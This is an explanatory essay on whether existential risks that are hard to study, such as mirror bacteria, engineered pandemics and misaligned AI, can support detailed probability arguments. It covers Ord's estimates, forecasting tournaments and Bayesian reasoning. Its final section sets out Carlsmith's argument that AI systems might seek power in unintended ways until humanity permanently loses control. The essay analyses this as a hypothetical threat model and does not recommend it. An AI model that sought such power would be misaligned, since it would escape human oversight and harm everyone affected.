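# Whether risks that are hard to study can support detailed arguments about existential risk

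## What makes a risk hard to study?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers have proposed many candidates, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (an AI system whose goals or behaviour differ from what its designers or users intended). They can study some of these using records and models tested against those records, but for others they have mostly arguments. A risk's scrutability is how far anyone can examine it with records, experiments, tested models, clear concepts and open checking. Philosophers and forecasters disagree about how much a detailed argument can establish about a risk with very low scrutability.

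### An asteroid and a mirror bacterium

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid wiped out the non-avian dinosaurs by throwing up so much dust that photosynthesis failed. Many scientists still suspected that mass extinctions were an illusion created by gaps in the fossil record. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) credit the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, which geologists identified in 1990, with convincing scientists that global catastrophes happen.

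Astronomers can directly measure the asteroids still in orbit. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which is large enough for an impact to have global effects, and estimates that about 50 more remain undiscovered. Each time a telescope finds a new object, astronomers compute its path for decades or centuries ahead and refine the result with every later observation, according to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025).

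Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides, and a mirror organism would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a warning from 38 scientists, argues that such a bacterium could evade immune defences that depend on molecular handedness. It argues that the bacterium would also resist the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in plants, animals and people. The scientists think the ability to make one is at least a decade away. With no past cases to observe, they had to infer its effects from chemistry, immunology and ecology. Most of them started out sceptical and ended up deeply concerned, but they call their analysis "necessarily uncertain"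 and attach no probability to the outcome.

### What counts as existential

The definition at the start of this section follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition covers more than extinction because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, some outcomes seem about as bad but leave people alive. Examples include a nuclear war after which the survivors never get back above subsistence, or a worldwide dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent.

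The wider definition is hard to apply because "potential" is hard to define. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of ever falling. If potential means the best future that remains possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because that future could still happen. She concludes that potential has to mean something like expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The definition then depends on a probability. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant approach to the field measures loss by utilitarian and transhumanist values (roughly, maximise total wellbeing and use technology to go beyond human biology) that most people do not hold. The wording of the definition matters little for the asteroid and the mirror bacterium, because their worst case is extinction, but it matters a good deal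 for dictatorships and stalled civilisations.

### The parts of scrutability

A risk is easier to study when there are past cases to count. Humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, so researchers can at best count related events, such as mass extinctions and the impacts that left craters. Mirror life has no related events to count. Adamala and colleagues note that evolution, which moves in small steps, could not have reversed the handedness of all of a cell's molecules at once. Mirror plagues therefore could not have occurred, so their absence from the fossil record is not evidence that mirror life is safe.

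When a full-scale event has not been observed, researchers can test its mechanism on smaller or more distant ones. In 1994, astronomers watched fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter, and a few left scars in the atmosphere larger than Earth (Astronomy, 2025). Researchers have tested only the components of mirror bacteria. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally lets an immune system display fragments of an invader, and that they do not reliably provoke antibodies. These results are evidence for one link in the argument, but they are far from showing how a reproducing mirror organism would behave in a forest, which no experiment has tested.

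A risk is also harder to study when its key terms don't refer to anything measurable. An asteroid's diameter can be measured in metres, but it is much harder to establish whether a change is permanent. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and AI technology makes it impossible to remove, but only its inner core knows this. The existential catastrophe has already happened, but the rest of the population can't tell and rationally goes on hoping that the regime will fall.

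The two opening cases differ most in whether they allow safe experiments. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid, and shifted its course without endangering anyone on Earth. The European probe Hera is on its way to inspect the result. For mirror life, the decisive experiment could itself be the accident. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that the first success might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of their report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, which doesn't require a mirror organism.

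A risk is harder to study when feedback comes too late to use. A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4* reports that the probability of it hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent in late January 2025 and had dropped far below that by late February. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* gives the peak as 3.1 per cent. Forecasters then found a 4.3 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon, which James Webb Space Telescope observations reduced to zero in February 2026. They had received feedback on both estimates with more than six years to spare. For mirror life, by contrast, the RAND researchers expect few reliable early warning signs.

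Last, outsiders need the details of an argument about a risk to check it. By NASA's count, observers around the world have submitted about 496.6 million observations of near-Earth objects to a shared clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. With a dangerous technology, the details a critic needs may also help someone build it. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, an outline of a separate project, includes an aim to "minimise information hazards", meaning harms that come from spreading true information. Researchers need not keep everything secret, however. The 2024 warning came with a 299-page technical report, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times.

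A risk can be easy to study in one of these respects and hard in another, as nuclear war is. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how burning cities could push soot into the stratosphere, dim the sunlight and ruin harvests, in work that drew partly on the Alvarez hypothesis. Their conclusion was controversial, but researchers can measure or model soot, sunlight and harvests. It is harder to study whether a leader would order a nuclear attack. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", a figure Greaves quotes. Nobody can rerun the crisis to see whether he was right, and the absence of war is consistent with both his estimate and a much lower one. The probability of the whole catastrophe depends on both the leader's decision and the physical effects, so even with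 good physics, any estimate of it would rest partly on a guess.

### Weinberg's trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of this kind trans-scientific. He defined them as questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's first example concerns very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators of the time accepted, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice, and even 60 per cent confidence would take 195 million. So many are needed because a small effect is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation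 between animals, and the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect. Weinberg calculated that raising the dose about thirtyfold would cut the requirement about eight-hundredfold, to 10 million. A trans-scientific question can still have some evidence bearing on it. In this case, indirect evidence suggested to Weinberg that the effect might not be proportional to the dose at low doses, though he considered that evidence only suggestive.

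Weinberg's second example is the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers know how often valves and control rods fail, and they can combine those rates into a figure such as one accident in 10 million years of operation. Observing such a rate would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. And no one can prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor can fail.

Expense is the obstacle in both examples, but Weinberg also recognised that individual people vary too much for precise prediction (he mentions Kennedy having to guess what Khrushchev would do) and that some questions inside science turn out to be about values. Mirror bacteria don't fit neatly under any of these obstacles, because the decisive experiment might one day be affordable but could cause the catastrophe. Weinberg's category is also all-or-nothing, whereas most of the risks listed as existential can be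 partly studied. His demand that scientists say where the science stops still applies to these risks. He thought neither side had been willing to do this in the bitter American dispute of his day over low-level radiation.

### Credence, priors and Bayes' rule

People state probabilities even for risks they cannot measure. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Greaves distinguishes it from evidential probability, which is how strongly the available evidence supports the claim regardless of what anyone believes, and from objective chance, such as a fair coin's even chance of landing heads. Anyone can state a credence about mirror bacteria, but it is much harder to establish whether that credence matches what the evidence supports.

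A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a specific piece of evidence or argument into account. Bayes' rule gives the credence they should hold afterwards, and it is simplest in terms of odds. (A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4.) The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

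P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H))

Suppose someone has a credence of 1 per cent that a new laboratory technique could cause a global catastrophe, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. An expert panel then investigates and issues a warning. If such a panel would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time when the technique was dangerous and 8 per cent of the time when it was harmless, the likelihood ratio is 10. The posterior odds are therefore 10 to 99, and the credence rises to about 9 per cent.

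Now suppose the panel had nothing to test and would raise a false alarm 40 per cent of the time. The ratio drops to 2 and the credence rises only to about 2 per cent, even if the warning is worded identically. Someone who began at 30 per cent would end at about 46 per cent. When the evidence would look much the same whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is close to 1, and the evidence does little to reduce disagreement between people who started with very different credences.

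### Probability, support and action

People arguing about existential risk often conflate how probable a catastrophe is, how well supported that estimate is, and what anyone should do about it.

Astronomers at one point gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, and a biologist might give a catastrophe from mirror bacteria nearly the same probability, 3 per cent. The astronomers derived their figure from recorded positions and knew which further observations would change it, while the biologist would be relying on judgement about steps that nobody has seen. A well-supported estimate can also change faster than a guess. The asteroid figure fell sharply within weeks because it was so closely tied to the data, whereas a guess can stay the same for years because there are no new data to revise it.

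Weak support for an estimate also does not show that the probability is low. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres consider the figure "of little scientific or academic value", and critics could say the same of later numbers, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's table of estimates. If Beard and Torres are right, Rees lacked good grounds for 50 per cent, but that does not show whether the right number is higher or lower.

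People sometimes decide what to do about a risk without settling the other two questions. Adamala and colleagues don't say how likely disaster is, but they recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, partly because the benefits look small and other methods could deliver most of them. Some rules for acting under uncertainty also need only rough probabilities, or none. Weinberg likewise separated the decision from the scientific questions in the American debate over supersonic airliners. He thought science had settled that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. He considered the effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer partly a scientific question and partly a trans-scientific one. He left it to politics to decide whether to build the aircraft, given what else the money could buy.

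## Are the risks that are hardest to study also the ones rated highest?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of eleven sources would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The table shows estimates from the book. The notes beside them are not Ord's and give only a rough idea of what researchers can examine.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | What researchers can examine |
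|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Nearby stars, observed explosions |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Craters, orbits, a near-complete list of large asteroids |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Past eruptions, though not the date of the next |
| "Naturally" arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Many past epidemics, under different conditions |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Physical effects, but not leaders' decisions |
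| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Tested models, past changes in temperature |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Partial data on resources and species loss |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | Mostly arguments |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Virology, but no full-scale case |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | Nothing directly |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Present systems, but not the future ones at issue |

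Ord puts the total at about 1 in 6, and nearly all of it comes from the last four rows. If the risks are independent, those four combine to about 17.6 per cent. The other risks add up to about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 300. Ord wrote that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks and that these are among the least well understood. He also called the case for AI the most speculative for any major risk in the book, but thought that a speculative case for a large risk could matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

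Ord asked readers not to take his numbers as completely objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) found even that margin surprisingly confident and half-jokingly suggested that the estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 50. A commenter replied that rounding to the nearest power of ten implies a factor of about three, because the halfway point between adjacent powers on a logarithmic scale is √10 (about 3.16) times the lower one.

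Whether errors in Ord's estimates would change the ranking depends on their size. Suppose he rated AI three times too high and nuclear war three times too low. AI would still rank well above nuclear war, at 1 in 30 against about 1 in 333. If both were wrong by a factor of 50, nuclear war would rank higher, at 1 in 20 against 1 in 500 for AI. Even if the asteroid estimate were also 50 times too low, asteroids would be at 1 in 20,000, still well below AI. Very large errors could therefore reorder the upper half of the table without reversing its two ends. Aird also points out that high estimates can be too high by a larger factor than they can be too low. A risk estimated at 1 in 10 could really be a hundred times lower, but it cannot be a hundred times higher.

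Readers also can't be sure what the AI figure covers. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to AI systems and deliberate misuse by people. Aird separates five possibilities. An AI system might not try to do what its operators want, or it might try and make a catastrophic mistake. It might also faithfully serve a malicious operator, follow values that humanity wrongly believes it holds, or do its job but destabilise something else, such as nuclear strategy. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 included all of these, so two people could accept the number and still disagree about what they expect to happen.

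### Where the ranking and scrutability come apart

The estimates at the two ends of the table fit the idea that people rate hard-to-study risks highest, and so do some comparisons in between. Astronomers can track an asteroid for decades, whereas volcanologists cannot say when a supervolcano will next erupt, and Ord rates a supervolcano a hundred times more likely than an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe. Climate change also has a lower estimate than AI. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) observes that climate researchers have models with some proven validity, evidence from earlier changes in global temperature, and precise concepts such as sea level.

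Other rows of Ord's table fit poorly with the idea that the risks hardest to study are rated highest. Risks that nobody has thought of are the hardest to study, yet Ord gives all unforeseen risks together a third of the probability he gives AI. He gives 1 in 50 to a category of other risks from human activity, which covers dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Researchers have very little to go on for several of these. Nuclear war and climate change have the same estimate as each other, although predicting nuclear war involves guessing whether a particular leader will give an order and climate modelling does not. Aird was also surprised that Ord rated miscellaneous environmental damage ten times riskier than natural pandemics, though he admitted that he had no real argument against it.

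The table also divides almost as neatly by origin as by scrutability. Natural hazards are near the top, with low estimates, and the products of recent or future technology are at the bottom. Ord has a separate reason for rating natural hazards low, which is that humans have survived them for roughly 2,000 centuries. If those hazards had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82 per cent. The long record therefore makes a high natural risk hard to believe, but it has no bearing on a technology that is ten years old. Ord notes that this argument applies less well to pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how they spread, and less well to permanent collapse or dystopia than to extinction.

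### Thorstad's "regression to the inscrutable"

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the way people arrive at rankings like Ord's is flawed. He criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible and that has given much attention to existential risk. In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert quote his description of the regression to the inscrutable, in which effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks".

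Thorstad developed the idea in a blog series called "Exaggerating the risks", which covers climate change before turning to AI (Thorstad 2023, *Blog update*). The climate posts examine crop failure, heat stress, sea level, tipping points and runaway warming, and he found no credible scientific basis for large estimates of near-term existential risk from any of them. He drew three lessons from these posts: estimates of existential risk can be inflated by orders of magnitude, the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim, and concern "regresses to the inscrutable", meaning it shifts toward risks that are harder to study.

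Thorstad often insists that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Leah Pierson objected that researchers have looked hard at asteroids and climate change and found little existential risk there, so whatever risk is left ought to lie where they have been unable to look. Thorstad agreed that if existential risk this century is high, it has to come from exotic sources. But he doesn't accept that it is high, and he thinks everyone should lower their estimates for the exotic sources too, because the more plausible scenarios have not held up.

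Sophie Gibert compared this to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but also believes, as prefaces often admit, that the book contains a mistake. Suppose a book has 50 sentences and a reader has confirmed that 49 are true. If the reader knows that exactly one sentence is false, it must be the fiftieth. Without that knowledge, the 49 true sentences are no reason to suspect the last one. Thorstad said that arguments for high existential risk resemble the second case, because nobody has independent evidence that one of the listed catastrophes will happen this century. Something will presumably end humanity one day, but he sees no reason to assume it is on anyone's list of ten.

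If ten independent risks each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18 per cent. If researchers then study nine of them and find that they pose essentially no danger, the total drops to 2 per cent. The tenth risk now accounts for all of the total instead of a tenth of it, even though nobody thinks it is more likely than before.

Thorstad thinks that last 2 per cent should be lowered too. His argument requires the ten cases to have something in common, such as a shared habit of overestimating danger. Nine failures are evidence against the tenth argument if the same people used the same style of argument each time, but they are weaker evidence if the tenth relies on quite different premises. His comparison to the boy who cried wolf assumes that all the warnings came from the same source.

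His definition also refers to *increasing* confidence, and Ord's table can't show an increase because it gives one person's credences at one time. The table shows that Ord's concern is concentrated on obscure risks, but the example of the ten risks shows that concern can become concentrated without any estimate going up.

### Three explanations of the pattern

Thorstad argues that when people who expect a catastrophe lose the argument about one danger, they retreat to claims that are harder to check. He told Pierson and Gibert that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once feared self-replicating nanobots so much that he founded an institute to build a superintelligence, which he saw as the only protection. Yudkowsky later concluded that the superintelligence would kill everyone. This fits Thorstad's explanation, but it is only one case, and Yudkowsky may have changed his mind because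 he found a better argument.

The same pattern would appear if researchers had examined the risks they could and found them to be low, which is roughly what Garfinkel argues. Thorstad himself supplies some evidence for this. He credits effective altruists with showing that a nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everybody, which people who were only looking for a reason to be afraid would have had little motive to publish.

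Another possible explanation is that novelty makes some risks both more dangerous and harder to study. A new technology can do things that nothing did before, so it could be more harmful than the hazards humanity has already survived, and it has no track record. Mirror bacteria would be an example. On this explanation, the correlation would exist without anyone making a mistake or moving their concern from one risk to another.

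To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need estimates from the same people over many years, taken before and after someone studied a risk closely. If concern shifts to whatever remains unstudied, finding that one risk is low should be followed by higher estimates for others that nobody has learned anything new about. If researchers are just working through a list, the other estimates should stay the same and the total should fall. The common-cause explanation predicts that people's first estimates will be high for new technologies, before any risk has been studied and found to be low, and that they will be high for a powerful technology even if it is easy to study. Researchers could also look for obscure hazards with no obvious power behind them. If those get high estimates too, obscurity itself explains some of the high ratings.

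One group of people should score how hard each risk is to study, and a different group should estimate its probability, with neither group seeing the other's answers. Otherwise, someone who thinks AI risk is overblown may also rate it as especially hard to study.

Ord's dozen estimates can't settle whether the risks that are hardest to study are also rated highest. They come from one author using one method, so a bias in his approach would affect all of them. Several are tied, two are catch-all categories, and Ord chose which risks to list. The comparison also depends on how one divides the risks. Splitting AI into Aird's five possibilities would replace one obscure risk that has a high estimate with five that have lower estimates.

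Other authors' estimates add support only if they reached them independently. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks answered an informal survey about extinction before 2100. Their median estimates were 19 per cent for all causes, 5 per cent each for superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent for a natural one. Aird judged the survey somewhat more pessimistic than Ord but in roughly the same range for the total, AI and engineered pandemics. He also warned that similar numbers might come from anchoring, where people stay close to a figure they have already seen, or from information cascades, where they copy one another. Most respondents came from a small field in which everyone read the same work.

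### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get beyond this circle was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The Institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts of events a year or two away had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate.

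*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts. Superforecasters then debated with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and all could revise their forecasts. Next, the Institute merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. The tournament had 59 questions, and people typically spent dozens of hours on it.

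The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can award such prizes for questions about extinction in 2100, so for some questions they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what their peers would say. This gives participants a reason to think hard about each other's views, but it is a poor substitute for checking forecasts against what happens, because a group can predict its own answers accurately and still be wrong about the risk.

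The Institute's full report of 2023 counted extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | about 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 |
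| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The superforecasters were much less worried than Ord, but they too rated AI as the most likely cause of extinction and natural hazards as the least likely in this list, so the pattern is not peculiar to him. Unlike Ord, they rated nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens. They also rated nuclear weapons above AI, at 4 per cent against about 2 per cent, when asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts still put AI first for such a catastrophe, at 12 per cent against 8 per cent for nuclear weapons. The ranking of risks that are hard to study therefore depends partly on who is asked and how bad an outcome they are asked about.

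### Do people disagree more about the obscure risks?

We would expect forecasters' estimates to be further apart when they share less evidence about a risk. Natural hazards and engineered pathogens fit this pattern very well, since the two groups agreed about natural hazards and differed by a factor of 100 on engineered pathogens. AI and nuclear weapons don't fit it, because the groups differed by nearly the same ratio on both, even though researchers know far more about nuclear weapons than about future AI systems. In percentage points, though, the groups differed more on AI (about 2.6 points) than on engineered pathogens (about 1) or nuclear weapons (about 0.5). Neither measure of disagreement ranks all the risks by how hard they are to study.

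Two kinds of pandemic make a cleaner comparison because they have the same outcome and differ only in origin. Clancy reports the final medians for a pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

| By the end of | Engineered: superforecasters | Engineered: experts | Natural: superforecasters | Natural: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 1.69% | 5% |
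| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 3.62% | 8.14% |

The experts' estimate for an engineered pathogen was about 4.9 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 5.3 times for 2050 and 2.6 times for 2100. For a natural pathogen, the ratios were 2, 3 and 2.2. The two groups disagreed more about engineered pathogens, which are harder to study, at every date, though only slightly more for 2100.

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates depended much more on a pandemic's severity than on its origin. Their estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill 1 per cent of humanity by 2100 differed by a factor of 2.6, while their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of 100. Clancy finds the same pattern when he converts the forecasts into the yearly danger from new biotechnology. The experts' estimate is about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction.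 Pandemics have killed 1 per cent of humanity before, but nobody has seen one go on to kill the last scattered survivors. Forecasters therefore have the least evidence about this step, and most of the disagreement arises there.

The gap can also change policy conclusions. Clancy asked whether faster science would do more good than harm if it also brought forward dangerous biotechnology. With the experts' extinction forecasts, in one version of his model, speeding science up is expected to do more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, this is true only if the future is enormously valuable. He calls the tournament the best available source of such forecasts and leans towards the superforecasters.

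Thorstad puts much less weight on these estimates. He told Pierson and Gibert that individual answers to questions about extinction vary widely, as one would expect if they contain a lot of noise and bias and very little information. He also argued that averaging makes this worse when the true probability is tiny. If nine people say one in a million and the tenth says 10 per cent, the mean is about 1 per cent, almost entirely because of the tenth answer. This is a fair objection to means, but the tournament's headline figures are medians, which one extreme answer can't raise in this way. A median still doesn't protect against a bias that most of the group shares.

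### Why the two groups did not converge

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts remained much more worried than superforecasters about most of the risks, even after the two groups had exchanged millions of words over several months with money at stake. The organisers had hoped that the experts would contribute knowledge, the superforecasters would contribute good judgement about probabilities, and the two groups would end up close together.

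Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. On extinction by 2100, the participants mainly had arguments to offer. A superforecaster could expect to hear a clever argument for danger whether or not the danger was real, so hearing one would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and give little reason to change a forecast. But the rule doesn't show that the participants reasoned this way. People who enter a field because they fear a catastrophe may also be hard to reassure, and forecasters who have done well by predicting that little will change may be slow to accept that a risk is high.

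The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their short-run accuracy gives little reason to trust one group more than the other.

They did not do equally well on AI. Both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that language models actually achieved on three standard tests:

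| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the actual results between two and three and a half times as much probability. The three ratios multiply to about 17, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts about AI if the tests were independent. But the tests are far from independent, because the unexpected general improvement of large language models raised all three scores.

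Even a full 17 would only be evidence about how fast AI systems improve. A forecast of extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them, and no test score settles either question. Someone who trusts the experts more about progress after 2025 should probably raise their estimate of AI risk a little, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but they have no comparable reason to adopt the experts' 3 per cent.

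### Percentages and very small numbers

Surveys of the public also produce high estimates. Leah Pierson mentioned surveys of Americans and Chinese people whose answers ranged from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 7, and asked Thorstad whether everybody could be wrong. He said they more or less were.

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some support to his answer. When the Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, the median was a few per cent. When it asked other people to answer in the form "1 in X", with a scale that showed the odds of rare events such as being killed by lightning, the median was less than one in a million. The two groups presumably knew the same things about extinction, so the difference of more than four orders of magnitude must come mostly from how the Institute asked. Someone who thinks extinction is very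 unlikely may well type 1 or 2 into a box followed by a percentage sign, because the number feels small.

The lower answer isn't necessarily the right one. People given a scale marked with events like lightning strikes tend to pick something in the same range, just as people given a percentage box tend to enter a small whole number. The experiment shows that many people have no stable credence of this kind for a survey to record. The effect should be strongest for risks that people can't look up, since anyone who knows the measured rate of asteroid impacts can convert it into either format.

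Specialists' answers are also inconsistent, though much less so. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked other researchers how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI systems was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent, even though this possibility is narrower and so can't be more probable.

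## What does ignorance do to a detailed risk argument?

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for misaligned AI is a single overall judgement, so a critic who disagrees has no step to dispute. A detailed risk argument breaks the catastrophe into steps, supports each one and often gives each a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the possibility that humans permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

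### Six premises and a product

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also model the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

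He gives each premise a conditional probability, which is its probability if all the earlier premises are true. The probability that all six are true is then the product:

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
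| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
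| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5.

Carlsmith supports the premises in different ways. The 65 per cent for premise 1 is a forecast of technical progress, and he invites readers to replace it with their own. For premise 2, he argues that planning is useful for many of the jobs people want done, but he leaves a 20 per cent chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do them instead. Premise 3 depends partly on instrumental convergence, a general theory that most goals give a capable planner a reason to gain power, and partly on the fact that developers can select AI systems by their behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he also thinks that training a system hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing would reveal many problems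 before deployment.

The threshold in premise 4, a trillion dollars of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give people warning before damage reaches that level, but he doubts that every developer would take enough care. On premise 5, he notes that societies have pulled back from dangerous technologies before, as the United States did with nuclear power after several accidents. He admits he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

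In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without saying in it which premises had changed. Small increases would have been enough, because raising each of the first five credences by about 15 per cent of its value (65 to 75, 80 to 92, 40 to 46 and so on) doubles the product.

Breaking the argument into premises shows where ignorance matters most. Carlsmith could lower premise 6 from 95 to 75 per cent and the product would still be about 4 per cent. Uncertainty about premises 3 and 5 can change the product much more. If both were 80 per cent instead of 40, it would be about 21 per cent, and if both were 10 per cent, it would be about 0.3 per cent. These are also two of the premises with the least direct evidence. Premise 3 is about how hard it will be to control the objectives of systems that nobody had built when Carlsmith wrote, and premise 5 is about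 how well the world would respond to a kind of disaster it had never had.

### How doubts about the steps combine

An analyst might know only that each step in a six-step argument has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The product is 1.6 per cent if every step is at 0.5 and 53 per cent if every step is at 0.9. Modest uncertainty about each step therefore leaves the analyst unable to tell whether the conclusion is a remote possibility or slightly more likely than not.

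The product reaches 1.6 or 53 per cent only if all six errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and on a logarithmic scale the typical size of the combined error grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If 0.5 and 0.9 mark the typical error on each step, the corresponding range for the product is about 4 to 19 per cent, which is still wide but much narrower than 1.6 to 53.

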